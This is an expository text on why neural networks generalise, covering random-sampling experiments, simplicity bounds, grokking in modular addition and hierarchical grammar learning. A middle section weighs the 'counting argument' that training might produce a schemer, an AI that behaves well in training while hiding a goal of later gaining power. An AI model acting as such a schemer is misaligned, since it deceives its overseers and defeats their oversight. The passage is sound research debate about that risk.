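If the prior mostly determines which fitting function training finds, networks should generalise without gradient descent. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested this with a method they call guess-and-check. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, checked whether the network classified all the training images correctly, and drew again if it didn't. The method uses no gradient and each guess is independent of the earlier ones, so it can favour one fitting function over another only because more weight settings compute it.

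The tasks had to be tiny. In the talk *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues describe using LeNet to tell apart two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, given 2 to 32 training examples. LeNet is a small convolutional network, but with over 10,000 weights it can classify all the training images correctly and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. The networks found by guessing nonetheless had test accuracy close to that of networks trained with SGD, and wider networks did better than narrow ones.

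Two networks can classify every training image correctly and still differ in loss, because loss also reflects how decisively a network separates the classes. Chiang and colleagues compared guessed and trained networks only at equal loss, after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. Without that matching, they note, SGD would have done much better than guessing, since most successful guesses had higher losses. The experiment therefore supports the claim that random settings *at a given loss* generalise about as well as trained ones. Gradient descent still matters for reaching low losses that guessing seldom reaches.

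Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that don't. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) accept the finding but attribute it to the network's architecture. They reproduced it with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. They argue that bad solutions with low loss exist, but that random sampling is unlikely to hit them because nearly all weight settings of an ordinary network compute simple functions.

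Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also sampled random networks until they fitted the training data, but found that these generalised worse than networks trained with SGD. They attributed the earlier parity between the two methods to choices about initialisation and loss normalisation. Their training sets, too, had at most 32 examples, because the number of guesses needed grows rapidly with each added example. A random labelling agrees with n two-class examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which for 32 examples is about one in 4.3 billion.

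Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got past this limit with a method from statistical physics. Every weight in their networks was +1 or −1. A program moved through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and kept a running estimate of how many settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy. It raised a combination's estimate at each visit and favoured moves towards combinations with low estimates. Once it was visiting all the combinations about equally often, the estimates showed the relative volume of each one, including the tiny region of perfect fits. Some runs took over 600 hours.

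The table compares the test accuracy of a typical random perfect fit with that of networks trained by gradient descent, for the smallest of the three architectures. Each task has ten classes, so guessing labels would score 10%. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

| Training images | MNIST, random fit | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
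| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

On MNIST, the random fit achieves about 38% of the trained network's improvement over chance with 30 images and about 83% with 600. The gap mostly shrank with more data in the other architectures too, but for a deeper network on MNIST it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias matters more as data accumulate. Two-valued weights and training sets of 600 images are far from ordinary practice, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to it. But a 30-point gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that SGD merely samples from the prior.

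Pakman and colleagues also point out a weakness in the volume hypothesis as an explanation. Whether a function generalises well depends on the intended solution, which the training data don't determine. The volume of the "good" functions therefore depends on both the network and the target. If the target is a scrambled string, the network's prior is unchanged, but the functions with large volumes are the wrong ones.

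### Does simplicity explain anything?

That weakness is close to the centre of a philosophical objection. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a preliminary paper of August 2026, Tom Sterkenburg, Daniel Herrmann and Jan-Willem Romeijn argue that the word "simplicity" hides a missing step in recent explanations of deep learning. Classical learning theory has a theorem connecting simplicity to good prediction, but it concerns the set of functions a learner can choose from. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of the one function the learner chooses, and Sterkenburg and his co-authors know of no comparable theorem about that.

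A short calculation makes the difference clear. Suppose a learner can choose among N functions, and take m independent random examples. A function with error rate ε fits them all with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If that number is below δ/N for every function with an error rate above some level, then the chance that *any* such function fits is below δ. Solving for the level gives the guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits has

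ε ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 64 examples, δ = 0.05 and a thousand functions to choose from, the limit is 15%. With all 2¹²⁸ functions it is 143%, which is no guarantee at all. Nothing in the derivation refers to the complexity of any individual function. The thousand functions could all be scrambled strings of 128 answers, and the limit would still be 15%. (Whether any of them would fit is another matter.)

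The obvious repair is to give each function f its own weight P(f), with the weights fixed before seeing the data and adding up to at most 1. Replacing δ/N with δP(f) in the same argument yields

ε ≤ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The guarantee now depends on the individual function. If P(f) shrinks with complexity, simple functions that fit the training data get tight limits on their expected error. Wilson's defence of deep learning uses a bound of this kind, with weights based on Kolmogorov complexity. In his view, a flexible model needs only this preference for simplicity to fit the training data perfectly and still predict well.

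However, the derivation works for *any* weights. A scrambled function with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ gets the same 15% limit as a simple function with that weight, provided it fits. The limit is low when the learner gave a high weight in advance to a function that turns out to fit, and favouring simple functions achieves this only when the data have a simple pattern. Sterkenburg and his co-authors make this point about the published bounds of this type, which are tight only when the functions that fit real data are compressible.

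They also argue that no function is simple in itself, because description length depends on the language of the description. If we describe every function on the 128 inputs by listing where it differs from a scrambled function g, then g has the shortest description possible, "no differences", and the function that always answers no becomes as complicated as g used to be. The number of adjustable numbers is also an unreliable measure of simplicity. The curves sin(ax) have only one, a, yet for any yes-or-no labelling of arbitrarily many suitably chosen points, some value of a gives a curve that matches it.

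Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems tend towards simplicity and that neural networks share this tendency across quite different kinds of data. In their experiments, networks designed for images could compress datasets from unrelated fields, and even untrained language models were biased towards low-complexity sequences. An object's measured complexity depends on the programming language used to describe it, but changing the language alters it by at most a constant, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length. That constant may be negligible for a large dataset, but for a string of 128 answers it can be larger than every difference in complexity that matters.

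Sterkenburg and his co-authors would accept much of this as a fact about data, but they treat the preference for simplicity as an assumption that suits some subjects, not a general principle of inference. They consider three places the assumption might come from. The world may be simple, scientists may collect and organise data in ways that make simple patterns available, or the preference may suit only particular fields. They support the last possibility by citing Teney and others, who found that standard networks are close to optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to learning from tabular data.

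Part of the objection does not apply to the measured prior. P(f) is the frequency of f in random draws from a particular network, and it is the same in any language. Lempel–Ziv complexity only summarises which functions have high frequencies. Mingard and colleagues can therefore explain why training finds one fit and not another without assuming that simple functions are more likely to be true. They need such an assumption to explain why the fit is *correct*, and their results on complex targets show what happens when the assumption fails.

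### The counting argument for scheming

A dispute about AI safety also involves the difference between the number of solutions and their total probability. A *schemer*, in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's sense, is an AI system that behaves well in training because it has a long-term goal of its own and expects good behaviour to help it gain power later. Its training record could be identical to that of a system with the intended goal. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out a *counting argument* that training might produce a schemer. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to behave well for now. So "more" schemers than non-schemers get high reward, and other things being equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

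Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope challenged this argument in an essay for the AI Optimists blog with a parallel one. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs, while an overfitting network can compute almost anything on them. By this reasoning, there are more overfitting networks, so SGD should select one. Their example uses networks that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10 to the power of 430,096,561 functions fit the examples. Only a vanishingly small share of these functions get even half of the other sums right, but the trained networks generalised.

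Functions that fit the training data but generalise badly belong in the count, because networks can represent them. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a lookup-table construction. Belrose and Pope cite work in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to reach such functions by adding a reward for wrong answers on held-out data. These networks had almost perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on a test set, and their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network with 98.5% test accuracy. The bad solutions are near the path that training takes, but ordinary training doesn't end at them.

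Belrose and Pope trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possible outcomes deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If we assigned equal probability to every orientation in which a die might come to rest, rather than to each of its six faces, we would expect dice to land constantly on their corners. Goals can also be divided finely or coarsely, and Carlsmith's argument does not specify a unit for counting them.

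Even with a well-defined unit, the last step of the argument fails. On seven-bit inputs the functions can be counted exactly, and if all those that fit were equally likely, a trained network would do no better than chance on unseen inputs. The measured prior differs from equal probability by many orders of magnitude, and the trained networks follow the prior. A larger number of schemers would therefore be no reason to expect one unless each was about as probable as the intended solution.

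### Weighting the count

Defenders of the counting argument can accept this and add the weights. Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that they had not addressed the counting argument he believes, which counts programs and gives shorter ones more weight. His account of double descent also relied on a preference for simple models. He objected that a bare count of functions could not predict how any system generalises. Carlsmith's report also contains an argument from simplicity: because a schemer can have almost any goal, training can give it a very simple one, whereas the intended goal must be specific and so more complex.

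The weighted argument can be written down. Suppose that a system's probability halves with each bit of its description, and that a schemer and an intended system are alike except in two respects. The intended system needs I bits to specify its goal. The schemer needs c extra bits for whatever makes it work out that it is in training and should behave well, plus a description of its own goal. Let q be the sum of 2⁻ᴷ over all the goals that would motivate scheming, where K is a goal's length in bits. Then

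probability of a schemer / probability of the intended system = q · 2^(I − c).

With I = 30 and q = ¼, schemers are 256 times as likely as the intended system if scheming requires 20 extra bits, and 4,096 times less likely if it requires 40. The number of possible goals hardly matters, since a million additional goals of 100 bits each would raise q by less than 10⁻²⁴. The outcome depends on whether the intended goal takes more bits to specify than the machinery of scheming does, and nobody has measured either length in a real system.

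Under the same weights, the argument for overfitting fails. A program that stores the 992 sums in a table needs about 14 bits for each, or about 14,000 bits in all, while a program that adds needs a few hundred at most. Even though there are many such tables, their total probability is negligible. A rule that adds correctly except under some condition can be much shorter than a table, but if it is wrong on half of all pairs, its chance of fitting 992 random examples is less than one in 10²⁹⁸.

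That last step does not carry over to schemers. Random examples eliminate rules that often go wrong on the kind of inputs seen in training, but a schemer, by definition, departs from the intended behaviour only in circumstances that did not arise in training. Networks' success on held-out data is therefore strong evidence against overfitting but much weaker evidence against scheming. Belrose and Pope cite findings by John Miller and colleagues that performance on familiar data predicts performance on fairly different test sets, but those test sets were not selected to expose a system that behaves differently once it has an opportunity to gain power.

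Belrose and Pope have other objections that still hold after the weighting. One is that if "simple" means "short in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions", then calling schemers simple just asserts that they are likely. This is the language problem again, and it applies to the numbers I and c above and to the claim that the intended goal is simpler.

They also doubt that a trained network has a separate slot for a goal, which training could fill with one goal as easily as another. The formula depends on something like this separation, because it adds the length of a goal to the length of everything else. In their view, a network learns many habits suited to particular contexts, and a "goal" is an observer's summary of the resulting behaviour. They argue that a network with general machinery able to serve any goal would have to carry information that is useless for its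 actual task, which makes such a design wasteful. If they are right, we cannot measure the complexity of a schemer's goal separately from that of its good behaviour in training, and a simple goal might come with a very long description of how the system pursues it. The argument is strongest for networks trained on narrow tasks. A system trained on a wide range of tasks has more use for general planning machinery, so the design could be less wasteful there.

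Finally, Belrose and Pope argue that networks are biased towards smooth functions, whereas scheming requires an abrupt change of behaviour when an opportunity arrives. This objection is weaker if the network represents the opportunity very differently from the situations in training, because a smooth function can still change a lot between distant points.

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he puts more trust in a "hazy" version of the argument, which he concedes is "not especially principled". Lots of ways of getting high reward seem to involve scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training would avoid them all. Belrose and Pope reply that researchers once found a hazy argument for overfitting persuasive, and experiments refuted it. But we can now explain why training avoids overfitting. The prior gives most functions very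 little probability, and random examples eliminate most of the inaccurate ones that remain. No one has measured the prior for scheming, and the training examples don't distinguish schemers from non-schemers. The hazy argument is a reasonable ground for not dismissing scheming, but it gives no estimate of how likely scheming is.

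## Modular addition: weight decay replaces a memorised table with a rule

Small networks trained on modular addition first memorise their examples, then replace the memorised table with a rule that gives the right answer for every input. Addition modulo 113 uses the numbers 0 to 112 and starts again from 0 when a total passes 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. These numbers make 113² = 12,769 possible pairs. The standard experiment trains a network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tests it on the remaining 8,940 or so.

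Each unseen pair could have any of 113 answers, so roughly 10 to the power of 18,350 different tables agree with the training examples, and only one of them is the intended solution. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4, so it has to work out the structure from the examples. The training and test sets together contain every possible input, so no condition goes untested, and a network with perfect accuracy on both computes the intended function.

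### Perfect training accuracy, then a long wait

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on tables of this kind and found that test accuracy could jump long after training accuracy had reached 100%. They called this *grokking*. In their best-known example, division modulo 97 with half of all pairs in the training set, the network fitted the training data almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalising until step 100,000 and needed nearly a million steps to do as well on the test set. (Networks learning English grammar can show a similar delay.)

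The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. On a task that combines rearrangements of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the table available, removing 1% of the data increased the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With some tables, the networks only memorised the answers they were given. This happened for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 even when they were given 95% of the answers. Power and colleagues remark that such data are effectively random to the network, which makes this case similar to that of the image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels.

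Of the training methods they compared on the rearrangement task, weight decay helped most, and it more than halved the data needed compared with most of the others. But they switched weight decay off for the division example, to show how late generalisation can begin, so any explanation of grokking that relies on weight decay also has to account for grokking without it.

### Addition by rotation

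In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what a network computes after it has grokked addition modulo 113. The network is a one-layer *transformer*, a small version of the networks behind language models. It has an attention step, which brings together information about the two numbers, followed by a layer of ordinary units. It outputs a score, called a *logit*, for each of the 113 possible answers, and its prediction is the answer with the highest logit.

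The network turns each number into an angle. With one full turn divided into 113 equal parts, 100 becomes 318.6° and 20 becomes 63.7°. The angles add up to 382.3°, which is 22.3° past a full turn, and 22.3° is the angle for 7. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine and adds angles with the school identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

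It then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113. The frequency k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly, because the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong one scores 0.998, whichever k the network uses. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail added up the scores from five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The wrong answers that score high differ from one frequency to another, so a wrong answer rarely scores high on all five. If the five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

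Nanda and colleagues tested this description by altering the network's logits. When they replaced the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines, test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much higher, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. So the formula accounts for the network's success, and the part of the logits it leaves out is mostly noise.

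Knowing the final algorithm made it possible to look for it earlier in training, using two measurements. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the rotation method becomes able to solve the task. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data after removing those frequencies, so it rises as the network stops depending on its memorised table.

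| Training epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the middle period the network builds the rotation method, but the training and test curves stay flat. The memorised table still adds misleading scores on unseen pairs, and test loss drops once the table has mostly gone. The sum of squared weights declines during the middle period and falls sharply during the last one, which suggests that weight decay drives both changes. These measurements can't predict when a new network will grok, because they require the key frequencies of the finished network.

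In this setup the network never grokked without some regulariser. Dropout at moderate rates led to grokking in every run, but a penalty on the sum of *absolute* weights never did at any of the three strengths tested. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the rotation method needs to be spread across many units, whereas a penalty on absolute weights encourages the network to rely on few. If so, weight decay and the penalty on absolute weights rank the memorised table and the rotation method differently.

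### What each solution costs

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason why weight decay favours the rotation method over a table. It starts from the fact that a network with perfect training accuracy can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. If the loss is cross-entropy, as is usual for classification, and the 112 wrong answers have logits of 0, raising the right answer's logit from 10 to 20 cuts the loss from about 0.005 to about 0.0000002. The simplest way to get larger logits is to enlarge the weights, but weight decay penalises large weights, so training settles where the two pressures balance.

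Suppose the network contains two *circuits* (internal mechanisms that turn inputs into logits), one a memorised table and the other the rule. Both give the right answer on the training pairs, so their logits add up there, and the network can reach the same confidence with more of one and less of the other. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. Relying more on the efficient circuit and less on the other keeps the training loss low and reduces the weight decay penalty.

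They built a toy model to check the reasoning. A circuit needs a norm of P to produce a logit of 1, and P·z^(1/κ) to produce a logit of z, where κ plays the part of the number of layers. (Doubling every weight in a simple network with κ layers multiplies its output by 2^κ.) The penalty is the square of the norm. With P = 1 for the rule and P = 2 for the table, the table is four times as expensive at any given logit. For κ = 1.2, the value they used, the cheapest way to reach a given total has the table contributing

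(1/4)^(1/(2/κ − 1)) = (1/4)^1.5 = 1/8

as much as the rule. For κ of 2 or more, the cheapest mixture contains no table at all. The strength of weight decay does not appear in either result.

Efficiency alone would not produce a delay. In their toy model, Varma and colleagues also made the rule slower to learn than the table, so the table grew first and the rule replaced it later. When they made the two equally fast to learn, test loss fell along with training loss. When they made the rule less efficient than the table, test loss never fell.

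### The critical dataset size

Nothing so far explains why the rule should be more efficient. Varma and colleagues argue that this depends on how much there is to memorise. A table has to store every new training pair, so the norm it needs for a given level of confidence grows with the dataset. The rule already gives the right answer for the new pair and does not need to change. For a handful of examples the table is surely cheaper, so there should be a crossover, the *critical dataset size*, at which the two cost the same. Below it, weight decay favours memorising. (Some penalties proposed for training an AI to report what it knows have a comparable crossover as the model itself grows.)

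To measure how much weight norm each circuit needed, they trained networks that contained only one of the two. They got the table by training on random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done. To get the rule, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks whose logits came almost entirely from the rotation method. The norm needed to produce a fixed logit rose with dataset size in the memorising networks but not in the rule-following ones. It varied a good deal between random starts for both kinds of network, and the memorising networks with the lowest norms needed less than the rule-following networks did.

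Varma and colleagues also used this account to predict an effect nobody had reported. If a network that has already learned the rule is trained further on a subset of the pairs smaller than the critical size, it should go back to memorising. The rule still gives the right answer on every pair in the subset, but a table for so few pairs would need smaller weights. In their experiments, when the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this *ungrokking*, and also found it on other arithmetic and rearrangement tasks.

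The change from high to low test accuracy was sharp and came at the same subset size whatever the strength of weight decay, as the arithmetic of penalties predicts for solutions that fit equally well. In ungrokking, weight decay leads a network from the intended solution to a contrived one, the reverse of what Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas saw when it led image classifiers away from a memorised table.

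When the training set is close to the critical size, both circuits might contribute to the output, giving intermediate test accuracy. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended up in this state. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. These results support the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allowed for such mixtures but didn't require them.

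However, the critical size varies between runs. One network trained from a random start on about 2,000 pairs reached a test accuracy of around 70%. In the ungrokking runs, 800 to 1,000 pairs were enough for the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues call the critical size an oversimplified concept because the starting weights and the course of training affect which version of each circuit the network finds.

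An earlier result also fits awkwardly with the efficiency account, on which the strength of the penalty should affect only how quickly the rule replaces the table. For addition modulo 53, Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 30% of the pairs never generalised at their usual weight decay but did at five times that strength. They suggest that a table for so few pairs is small, so a stronger penalty is needed to favour the rule. However, the runs with weaker weight decay may have ended too soon.

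### Other ways to compute the same sums

Weight decay can favour a rule over a table without determining which rule the network learns. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found several internal algorithms, all with perfect accuracy. They call the rotation method the *Clock*. Another, the *Pizza*, also places the numbers on a circle but uses the midpoint between the two inputs.

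A 12-hour clock face shows how this works. The pairs 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both make 8, and their midpoints both lie on the line through 4 and 10. The pair 9 + 11 also makes 8 on a clock, and its midpoint lies on the same line, on the other side of the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can identify the sum from the line nearest to the midpoint. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10.

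Networks compensate for this by using several circles, with different pairs opposite each other on each circle. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to its most important circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles got all of them right.

Whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza depended largely on its architecture. The Clock requires multiplying quantities from the two inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied how freely attention could respond to the inputs and found a sharp boundary between strong attention, which produced Clocks, and weak attention, which produced Pizzas. Wider networks needed stronger attention to produce a Clock. Many networks used neither method. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers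 arranged the numbers on circles, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyse.

How different these algorithms are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clocks and Pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders after several divisions. The choice of algorithm doesn't matter to a designer who only wants correct sums, since these networks all correctly add all 3,481 pairs. It could matter on a task with inputs that no test covers.

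### Grokking without weight decay

The more serious challenge to the efficiency account is that some networks grok without weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that grokking without weight decay is so rare because a rounding error often stops training before the network can generalise.

The cross-entropy loss is computed by adding up the exponentials of all the logits. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so adding a number smaller than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the right answer's logit is about 16 ahead of the others, their exponentials are too small to change the sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the part of the gradient that would strengthen the right answer disappears. A network that has memorised its training data reaches this state easily, because after 100%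 training accuracy most of each update scales up the weights, which raises the logits without changing any prediction.

Prieto and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the rounding errors. They replaced the exponential in the loss with a function that grows more slowly, and networks that had been stuck at chance on addition modulo 113 now grokked without any regulariser, even though their weight norm rose substantially. They also deleted the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, so that training could no longer reduce the loss just by scaling them up. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no period of memorisation. They conclude that the main roles of weight decay in grokking are to prevent rounding errors and to counteract this scaling of the weights.

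Input encoding also matters. When Prieto and colleagues represented each number as a random 14-bit string instead of giving it its own input, the data became harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy rose together. Grokking also occurs outside transformers. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, text and molecules, and traced it to the size of the weights. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression.

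Grokking clearly requires neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm. Varma and colleagues had already conceded that weight decay isn't necessary, calling their efficiency explanation incomplete, and guessed that gradient descent has an implicit bias that works in the same direction. Some theory supports that guess. Prieto and colleagues cite a proof by Lyu and Li that, for a broad class of networks, gradient descent keeps increasing the *normalised margin* after the network fits its training data perfectly. The normalised margin is the right answer's lead over its closest rival relative to the size of the weights, which is very nearly what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. A network's total norm can therefore grow while the network shifts towards the more efficient circuit, provided that rounding errors don't stop training first.

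The experiment with the altered gradient also fits this reading. If each small step is at right angles to the current weights, their norm barely changes, and the network can reduce its loss only by getting better logits from the same norm. Prieto and colleagues did not measure the efficiency of the two circuits, so this is an interpretation of their result.

Ungrokking is harder to explain through rounding errors. A network that has learned the rule already gives the right answer for every pair, and a rounding error that stopped training would leave the rule in place. Explaining why the network goes back to a table when the training set shrinks still requires a preference for the table over the rule on small datasets.

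## English questions: whether architecture decides which grammar is learned

Test accuracy shows whether a network has found the rule for modular addition, but it may not show which rule a network has learned for English questions, because two different rules can pass the same held-out test. To turn "The newt does laugh" into "Does the newt laugh?", a speaker moves the auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does" or "can") to the front. The result is the same whether the speaker follows the *linear rule*, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, or the *hierarchical rule*, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

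The two rules form different questions from "The newt that does sleep can laugh". The hierarchical rule gives "Can the newt that does sleep laugh?" and the linear rule gives "Does the newt that sleep can laugh?", which isn't English. A learner has to recognise "that does sleep" as a relative clause inside the subject to apply the hierarchical rule, but needs only word order to apply the linear one. If the training data contain no questions formed from sentences like this one, the linear rule is a shortcut that gets every training question right.

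Linguists discussed this tie long before anyone tested neural networks on it. In his *argument from the poverty of the stimulus*, Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions that separate the two rules, yet everyone who learns English learns the hierarchical one, so humans must have an innate bias towards hierarchical rules. Other linguists, including Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz, dispute that children hear so few of these questions. An experimenter can exclude all such questions from an artificial learner's training data.

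### Reading in order and reading along a tree

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, generated 100,000 training examples from a small grammar with 75 words. The last word of each input marked whether the network should copy the sentence or turn it into a question. In training, sentences with a relative clause on the subject appeared only as copying examples. McCoy and colleagues then had the trained networks turn sentences such as "the newts who don't fly do see my yak" into questions, and recorded whether the first word was "do", which follows the hierarchical rule, or "don't", which follows the linear one. Nearly all the networks produced one of these two auxiliaries over 98% of the time, so a low score for the hierarchical rule indicates use of the linear rule rather than some other error.

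They first tested *recurrent networks*, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary as a list of numbers. A second recurrent network then writes the output from the summary. They compared three designs for updating the summary (SRN, GRU and LSTM), each with and without *attention*, which lets the writing network use information from earlier stages of reading. Attention selected those stages either by position alone or by both position and content. The table shows how often the first word followed the hierarchical rule, as the median of 100 runs.

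| Design | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SRN | failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

These choices changed which rule the networks learned, though none has an obvious connection to grammar, and the two kinds of attention had opposite effects in SRNs and GRUs. McCoy and colleagues traced part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs to the range of the numbers in each network's summary. A GRU keeps these numbers within a fixed range, whereas some of an LSTM's can grow, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count words and so to track position. Limiting the range in the LSTM with attention by position raised its score from 5% to 43%, and removing the limit from the matching GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

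Scores also depended on the *random seed*, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the examples. Across seeds, the SRN with content-based attention scored from 17% to 90%.

McCoy and colleagues then built the grammar into the architecture by using a network structured around a *parse tree*, which shows how words group into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. The network combined words in the tree's order into one summary of the sentence, then expanded this summary along a second tree to produce the output. It chose the hierarchical auxiliary 99% of the time and got 69% of whole questions exactly right. The other networks got almost none exactly right, even when they chose the right first word.

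A second task tested whether the recurrent networks that did well on questions had a general preference for hierarchy. The networks had to put past-tense sentences into the present. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims" to agree with "zebra", but a linear rule that uses the nearest noun gives "swim". The training sentences again fitted both rules. The recurrent networks, including the GRU that had scored 78% on questions, made the verb agree with the subject at most 5% of the time. The tree-structured network did so 94% of the time.

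### What the tree supplied

The tree structure biases the model against the linear rule but does not prevent the model from learning it. When McCoy and colleagues trained the same architecture on questions that only the linear rule could explain, it always chose the first auxiliary, as that rule requires.

The preference depended on the tree being correct and controlling the order of computation. With trees that simply grouped each word with everything after it, the network scored 5% on questions and 7% on tense. An ordinary GRU given the correct grouping as brackets in the text scored 35% on questions and 0% on tense.

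The network received the correct tree for the output as well as the input, which is a lot of information. The shape of a correct question's tree shows that the relative clause keeps its auxiliary, and this is a strong hint about which auxiliary has moved. The results fit this reading. Networks with a tree only on the input side scored 13%, while those with a tree only on the output side scored 90%, although the latter failed the ordinary test.

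McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning syntax as humans do may require an architecture with syntactic structure, at least when the learner has only text. They noted that children also hear intonation and see what sentences refer to, and may be more inclined than networks to apply what they learn from one construction to another. A tree-structured network works for a designer who knows the form of the intended rule and can get the parses. Later experiments showed that networks without trees can also learn the hierarchical rule, though less predictably.

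### Training after the test score stops improving

Early experiments with transformers also found a preference for the linear rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, argued that those experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained transformers on the same two tasks for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds for each network depth. Accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences soon reached its maximum, while average accuracy on the kind of sentence withheld from training was still below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. With further training, average accuracy on the withheld kind rose to around 80%, and several runs came close to 100%.

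They call this *structural grokking*, after the delayed generalisation seen in modular addition. In modular addition, test accuracy rises when the network generalises, so a designer can see the change in the test score. In structural grokking, the ordinary test score is already near perfect while the network follows the linear rule, and it stays near perfect when the network switches rules. Early stopping based on that score can therefore leave a network with the linear rule.

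Depth also mattered. When Murty and colleagues tried networks of two to ten layers, most runs succeeded at intermediate depths, while very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. Success was better predicted by how closely a tree-shaped computation could approximate the network's internal processing, and the approximation was closest at the depth that worked best. The size of the weights didn't explain the pattern, because it grew during training at every depth.

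### Predicting the whole sentence

Training time isn't the whole explanation. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed that Murty and colleagues had also used a different training objective from the earlier studies. They used *language modelling*, in which a network predicts every word from the words before it, so their networks had to predict the original sentence as well as the question. The earlier studies had scored their networks only on the question.

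Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on English questions, training for 300,000 steps with each. With language modelling, an average of about 75% of answers were hierarchical, and some of the five seeds reached 100%. No other objective matched this, even when the researchers varied the size of the networks. The closest was a 12-layer network that handled input and output in the same way as the language model but was scored only on the output. It averaged 60%, and three of its five runs reached 100%. Only language modelling scored consistently well across all five of their tasks.

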